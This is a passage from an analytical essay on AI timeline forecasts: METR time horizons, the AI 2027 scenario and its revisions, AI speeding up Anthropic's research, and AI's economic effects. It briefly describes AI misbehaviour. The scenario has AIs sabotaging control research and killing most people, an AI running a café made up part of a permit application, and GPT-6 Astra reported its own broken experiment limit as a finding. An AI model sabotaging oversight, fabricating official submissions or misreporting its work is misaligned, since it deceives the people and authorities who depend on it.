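The two findings are partly compatible, because the last small gains in a single model's task length can be very expensive, as Ord found, while the next model does the same tasks cheaply. Redwood also tested whether spending explained the trend by capping the AI's spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, or about $31 for a job worth $1,000 of an engineer's time. Horizons still doubled about every three months. If higher spending per task had caused most of the growth, the cap should have slowed it considerably. Costs are therefore a good reason to doubt that a newly measured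 horizon is already affordable, but they give little reason to expect the trend to stop.

### Limits on computing power

Training costs are harder to avoid. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the computing power used for AI has grown three- to fourfold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 81 to 256. Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, spending would have to rise 20- to 64-fold. The essay forecasts slower growth after about 2030, because keeping up the current rate would cost trillions of dollars. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms and chips.

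The essay also gives a reason for an earlier slowdown. While reinforcement learning used only a small part of a company's computing power, the company could expand it very quickly. Making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the company's total computing power if it starts at 1% of the total, but requires five and a half times the total if it starts at half. The best guess in the essay was that horizons would start to grow more slowly in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. METR's November measurements show no slowdown so far.

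A limit around 2030 would come too late to prevent month-long horizons. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would grow to about 1,400 hours, or over eight months of full-time work, after three more years of doubling every seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 41,000 hours, or some 20 years of work, although a task that long would almost certainly be a collection of shorter ones.

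## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

To get a date for transformative AI from METR's trend line, a forecaster also has to estimate how long a time horizon would let an AI company do without its engineers, and what would happen next. The AI Futures Project published its answer in April 2025 as *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated events. The group has since graded the scenario's accuracy twice and revised its forecasts four times.

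### The story and its dates

The AI 2027 scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 OpenBrain improves its AI software 1.5 times as fast with the agents as it would without them, and by the end of that year 1.9 times as fast. In early 2027 the agents come close to automating all coding, and China steals the company's model. Better AIs then do better research, which produces still better AIs. AI 2027 calls this loop an intelligence explosion. In about a year it takes OpenBrain from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

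Staff then notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging research on controlling them, and the story splits into two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and gets lucky. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the team had tried to write a happy ending that relied less on luck, but could not make one realistic.

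Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, admitted in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change", although their median forecasts were already later. He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

AI 2027 depicts faster progress than its authors expected. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches AGI within about two and a half years of publication, whereas Lifland's median forecast was about six years away. If AGI arrived exactly at his median, events would move at less than half the scenario's pace.

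### Grading the first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the pace of progress on each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
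| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The slowest measure was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a given kind of work. The authors decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, though they doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

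The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first and got 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

One grade also depended on an error in a graph. AI 2027 was published with a chart of how fast time horizons were expected to grow, but the curve on it was wrong. METR's measurements of the 80% time horizon rose at 0.66 times the pace of that curve. They rose at 1.04 times the pace of a later, corrected curve, which shows what the April 2025 model should have produced for the scenario. The corrected curve is the fairer test of the model, but the original was the forecast that readers saw in 2025.

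In AI 2027, OpenBrain's intelligence explosion runs from about January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after the scenario's publication. If progress continues at the graded pace of 0.65 times the scenario's, those figures become 32 and 49 months, which moves the explosion to between December 2027 and May 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved it later again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

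In August 2026 they raised the grade to between 70 and 90%. It may have risen partly because they dropped the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025, when SWE-bench had been well behind. They also conceded two clear misses: the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and public concern about AI had barely changed in the survey they had chosen to track it.

### Longer, then shorter

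The authors' forecasts have changed more than the grades, and so has the milestone they forecast. From December 2025 they mainly forecast when the automated coder would arrive, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 they switched to the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company with it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

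| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 dates moved the forecast back more than they appear to, because an automated coder is an easier milestone than AGI. Kokotajlo now expected an automated coder more than a year later than he had once expected AGI.

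The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of this about three months later. New models had kept time horizons growing on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also begun to sell very well, with Anthropic's Claude Code earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

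Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He could not have determined by measurement which figure was right. The reduction removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, that brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to see a serious weakness in the time-horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that it was unclear whether *any* finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which he found encouraging because he had chosen the inputs without first working out the results.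 Still, he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledged that he and his coauthors might have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed.

The August medians also have wide uncertainty around them. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically possible and that no government steps in to slow them down.

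### Kokotajlo's August calculation

Of the three methods, the authors preferred coding uplift, and its simplest version needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the amount AI adds is the uplift minus 1. If that amount doubles every *d* months, the wait for uplift to rise from *u* today to a target *U* is:

months = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, an uplift of 2. He also estimated that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026 puts the automated coder in May 2028.

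The first row below is his calculation, and the others change one or two of the inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling time (months) | Target uplift | Wait (months) | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
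| 4 | 3.5 | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 20 | 53 | January 2031 |

Raising the target to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months to the result. Today's uplift matters much more because estimates of it vary so widely. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. When asked in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. Moving from 1.2 to 4 changes the result by 20 months.

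The doubling time comes largely from the same staff surveys. Over seven months, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so the amount AI added grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Taken at face value, this implies a doubling every two months. The estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because the second survey coincided with Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

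If staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, the starting level is wrong but the doubling time is still right. The doubling time would also be wrong if staff exaggerated more as the models improved. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in a risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

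Kokotajlo's median was six months earlier than the date this simple calculation gives. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI does more of the coding and speeds up the development of its successors.

### What changed in November

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which they wrote in a hurry because they thought the news urgent. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, which they defined as AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Lifland had not expected even an automated coder until 2030.

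They calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measured pace of 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up put Anthropic five months ahead of OpenBrain on the measure that had been furthest behind at the start of the year.

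An outcome that the model gave a 4% chance seems to have happened, so either the model or the measurement was wrong. The authors mostly blamed the model and re-estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
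| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but they are not independent, because nearly all the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The last method also discards the great majority of the model's runs, so its forecast comes from the few unusual ones in which AI research took off early. Adding the requirement of a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted date later.

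The forecast again assumes that no company deliberately slows down much. On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). If companies follow his advice, a superhuman AI researcher might not appear in 2027, and nobody would know whether the forecast would otherwise have been right.

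### How much outsiders can check

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Most of the evidence that convinced them is secret, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential. METR added that much of this evidence could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

The main public evidence is a chart of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's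 earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Scores on many of the tests are also close to the maximum.

Mowshowitz concedes that the chart, if limited to public models, could show a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, because they continue to climb steeply after the jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. In that case, part of the past year's progress was a one-time jump, and the continuing acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

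There is even less public evidence about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but Anthropic removed its reasons for crediting AI with about 80%. AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025.

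METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. The secrecy around METR's judgement does not make it wrong, and Anthropic's own statements point the same way. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

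### How much faster the researchers must be working

Making AI researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a much smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that if AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is just part of the research work, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. The rest comes mostly from larger training runs and more data.

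Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Suppose better algorithms supply 60% of progress and everything else continues at the old rate. For the total to double, algorithms must improve *a* times as fast, where:

0.6 × *a* + 0.4 = 2, so *a* = 2.7

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which output depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing power, labour has to increase by a factor of 2.7², or about seven. Her own range is four to nine, which she raises to around ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold uplift is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would not have the same effect, since large teams get in each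 other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the hidden evidence. Her result also depends heavily on the number she starts from. When METR includes all developers, the pace is 1.4 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, its share is a speed-up of 1.32, and the same steps give a labour uplift of only about 2.4. The public estimates are therefore consistent with Anthropic's researchers working anywhere from a little over twice as fast to ten times as fast.

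Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but is less sure that an explosion would follow. An explosion would require each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to make the next improvement larger or quicker, even without more computing power. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour is useless without extra computing power, but they do not test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific ones.

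### Other companies, and what AI cannot yet do

The speed-up probably differs from company to company. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets much less help from AI than its rivals, because its models are worse at coding, machine learning research and working as agents, and because the company probably uses them less well. Its speed-up could be substantially larger if most of its staff use Anthropic's models, which the same piece considers possible. Outsiders would struggle to see a speed-up of 1.15 in test scores, because the scores move unevenly from one model to the next.

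A tenfold uplift in research speed would require AI to do 90% of the work, assuming it did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Doing half the work would give an uplift of only 2. This calculation is crude. People still have to check the results, which lowers the uplift, but AI also helps with tasks it cannot finish alone and lets researchers run experiments they would otherwise have skipped. OpenAI's public goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman one.

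The 2027 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher also requires AI to direct research without people, but so far AI has mostly sped up research that people direct. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

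## AI's effect on work and the economy

Any speed-up is much harder to find outside the AI companies. American nonfarm businesses produced 2.1% more per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from November. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, before ChatGPT existed. This lack of acceleration is strong evidence for the view that AI is changing the economy slowly.

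A modest gain could easily go unnoticed in national figures, though. Narayanan estimated a gain from AI of less than one percentage point, and yearly productivity growth varies by about that much anyway. It was 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's US productivity bulletin.

Statisticians also revise the figures, sometimes by a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 at 1.9%. The agency later raised its productivity figures for that period because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. Quartz (2026) reports that the agency also cut its estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 0.8% to 0.3%. With revisions this large, no one could tell whether AI had added half a percentage point to growth. If AI had raised output per hour by 10%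 in a year, the gain would have been visible despite ordinary revisions.

### From code to finished software

Programming is the best place to look for a larger effect, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers' tools record each step of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' activity changed.

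The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| Measure | Level after adoption (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
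| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, the figure people usually quote for the rise in coding activity, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gain is smaller for releases because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it.

They estimate how tightly these human steps limit output. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification for this example, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

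output = (½ × *c*^−3 + ½ × *h*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code reaching the stage and *h* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. To get past that limit, a company has to hire more reviewers, make them faster or let AI do some of the reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the extra software. Since mid-2025, new apps have become more common on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly more common on Google Play, and hardly more common on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones. The data do not distinguish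 between these explanations.

Developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as a busy project began. The researchers tried to account for this by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on tools without AI. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they had no data on the software that companies write for their own use. Lines of code and releases are also imperfect measures of output, because AI can write ten lines where a person would write three, and one release may now contain more improvements than it used to.

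### Do programmers finish sooner?

A randomised trial avoids the bias that can arise when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature projects that they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

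Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The trial is small and the tools are now old, but the developers' mistake matters because much of what companies report about AI's benefits also comes from asking staff.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results alongside the first:

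| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

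A trial could greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three, for a total of 34 hours out of 100. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

The tasks that developers did submit provide some evidence against a very large bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and only 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations were right in direction but too high. However, the tasks they withheld could have been different, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how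 long each task took.

Trials inside large companies have had more favourable results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers given an early AI autocomplete tool completed an estimated 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%.

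The age of the code may explain part of the difference. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and found that starting to use AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects the rise was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial involved long-established projects, where AI seems to help least.

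In June 2025, the technology chief of the company in this study asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target in the tenth month.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month whose use of AI had not changed, and their main estimate was a gain of 46%. Two other statistical methods gave 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with practice. In their data, the gain was about 50% after three months of using AI and nearly 100% after nine.

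A target can also encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers had no measure of how valuable the additional code was.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, much as Demirer and colleagues' model predicts. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but problems that make code harder to maintain might take years to appear.

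### Tests that resemble real jobs

Much other work lacks the clear instructions and quick feedback that programming has. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin compared several tests meant to capture this messier kind of work.

OpenAI's GDPval is the least realistic of these benchmarks. It consists of separate, well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations, such as estate agent and financial adviser. In September 2025, human graders preferred the best models' answers to those of human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The true improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the graders changed from people to AI. Wiblin is confident that the improvement is real, because less than a year earlier AI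 graders had also preferred the human answers.

Vending-Bench 2 tests AI models on a whole simulated job. Each model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine, choosing stock and negotiating with suppliers. In a year, the amount models finished with rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make over $60,000. The score partly reflects willingness to bargain ruthlessly, and some newer models earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically.

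Andon Labs put AI in charge of two real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. At the café, the AI hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission for outdoor seating, using a floor plan it had made up. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. After two months the café had sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

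Neither business shows how a person would have done with the same premises and money. Many new cafés lose money, and two businesses are too few to measure a success rate. The two businesses do show that AI could handle much of the daily administration, but it paid little attention to long-term strategy. Wiblin considers this the main weakness of the AI running the shop.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. The models received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

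In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65% of what Epoch requires from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

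In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six newer models tested met the standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Conventional tests can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does this kind of work.

If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. That would be very fast, but one organisation's 11 tasks can't establish a trend. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Dropping tasks that AI can already do keeps a test useful for comparing models, but makes the average score rise more slowly than AI's ability to do the job.

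Wiblin's main complaint is that nobody can yet say whether AI is improving faster on clean tasks or messy ones. The vending machine results show why this is hard to tell. If earnings keep rising by $9,000 a year, models will reach the human figure of $60,000 in about five and a half years. If earnings keep growing tenfold each year, they will reach it in nine months. Two scores are too few to tell which pattern fits better, and earnings in a game may not rise in step with the ability to manage a business.

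AI's effect on work depends partly on how much models learn about messy work from the automatically marked tasks that companies train them on. If solving coding problems also makes a model better at managing a project, more training of the same kind may be enough to make it good at messy work. If little carries over, AI could become far better than people at programming while remaining mediocre at managing a café. Wiblin knows of no published evidence that settles how much carries over.

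### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offered an explanation for this pattern in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They expect AI to progress through invention, product development and widespread adoption, with each stage slower than the one before.

AI products lag behind advances in models because developers have to make a model dependable at a particular job. A model that passes a law exam may still be unable to do most of a lawyer's work. Adoption lags because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their procedures, as factory owners did with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, since companies and regulators there will want evidence before they trust AI. They also expect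 people to spend more of their time supervising AI, which would limit how fast it could take over whole jobs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not claim that every possible AI would be a normal technology. In a November 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, they and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. The two groups disagree largely about whether that will happen.

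AI companies' revenue growth is the most direct challenge to skeptics of AI's economic impact. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing about eightfold a year in the first half of 2026, probably faster than any industry of that size ever has. Anthropic was also charging more than it cost to run its models. He considers the claim that AI is useless a "dead argument", because companies are unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on something that does nothing for them.

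Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second, according to Fortune's report on the company's stock market filing. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year.

AI companies' revenue is still small compared with the economy. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year. Even if every customer were American, that would be roughly 0.3% of American GDP. If customers gained twice what they paid, their net gain would be another 0.3%, which could easily go unnoticed in the productivity figures. If the two companies' revenue grew by 47% every quarter, it would reach $1 trillion a year by early 2028, or about 3% of American GDP. By then, there should be a clear effect in the productivity figures if customers are getting their money's worth.

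Revenue from AI tools can also grow much faster than their users' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. The company may still have gained, since $856 is far less than a developer's monthly pay, but its spending would be a very misleading measure of how much more its developers produced.

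Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have adopted AI extremely quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. This shows that a software product can spread without taking decades. It is much weaker evidence of how employers have reorganised work, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week and an engineer who spends all day with an AI agent each count as one user.

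The most serious reply is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about AI remote employees. In one small example, AI wrote more code than people could review, and within a year AI was reviewing most of it. If AI can remove each bottleneck it creates, the limits that Demirer and colleagues estimated for 2022 to 2026 will not apply for long.

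Nobody yet knows how far this will go. At that company, people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes. At the Stockholm café, the AI filled in the permit application but made up part of it, so somebody had to be responsible for what it submitted. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where law or public trust requires a person to be responsible, however good the AI becomes.

### Slow adoption or missing capability?

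Weak productivity figures could mean that firms are slow to use capable AI or that AI cannot yet do most of their work. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, AI's effects on the economy could keep growing for years even if models stopped improving. But a better model could bring those effects suddenly if the obstacle is what AI can do.

Epoch's test nearly removed the barriers to adoption, because the employer was willing, the models had the access they needed, and no regulator or union stood in the way. The models still failed most of the tasks, so the obstacle for that kind of work was capability. When a model did become good enough at basic charts, Epoch began to automate part of that work within months. A small research group that studies AI will adopt it more readily than a hospital, so this short delay may not be typical.

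If AI's limited capability is holding back its use, use should jump soon after a better model appears, before companies have had time to retrain anyone. This seems to have happened in programming. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5, and in December he called agents a "powerful alien tool". He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests their company attributed to AI also rose fastest after that release, eventually reaching about 90%.

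The developers produced more the longer they had used AI, which suggests that practice mattered as well as better models. The researchers tried to separate the two effects but could not, because developers were using AI more each month as the new models came out. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A company could settle the question by keeping some teams on an older model for six months. If those teams improved as fast as the others, practice would be the main cause.

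New firms have no old procedures to replace, so if adoption is the main obstacle, those built around AI should soon produce far more per worker than established competitors. If capability is the obstacle, AI will fail at the same tasks in these firms as it does elsewhere. Andon Labs' businesses are an extreme case, and their losses suggest that AI is not yet ready to manage a firm alone. It would be more useful to compare ordinary companies whose staff work with AI from the start with older ones in the same trade.

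AI can do some tasks but is too expensive to use for them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks. Other work is mostly done away from a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

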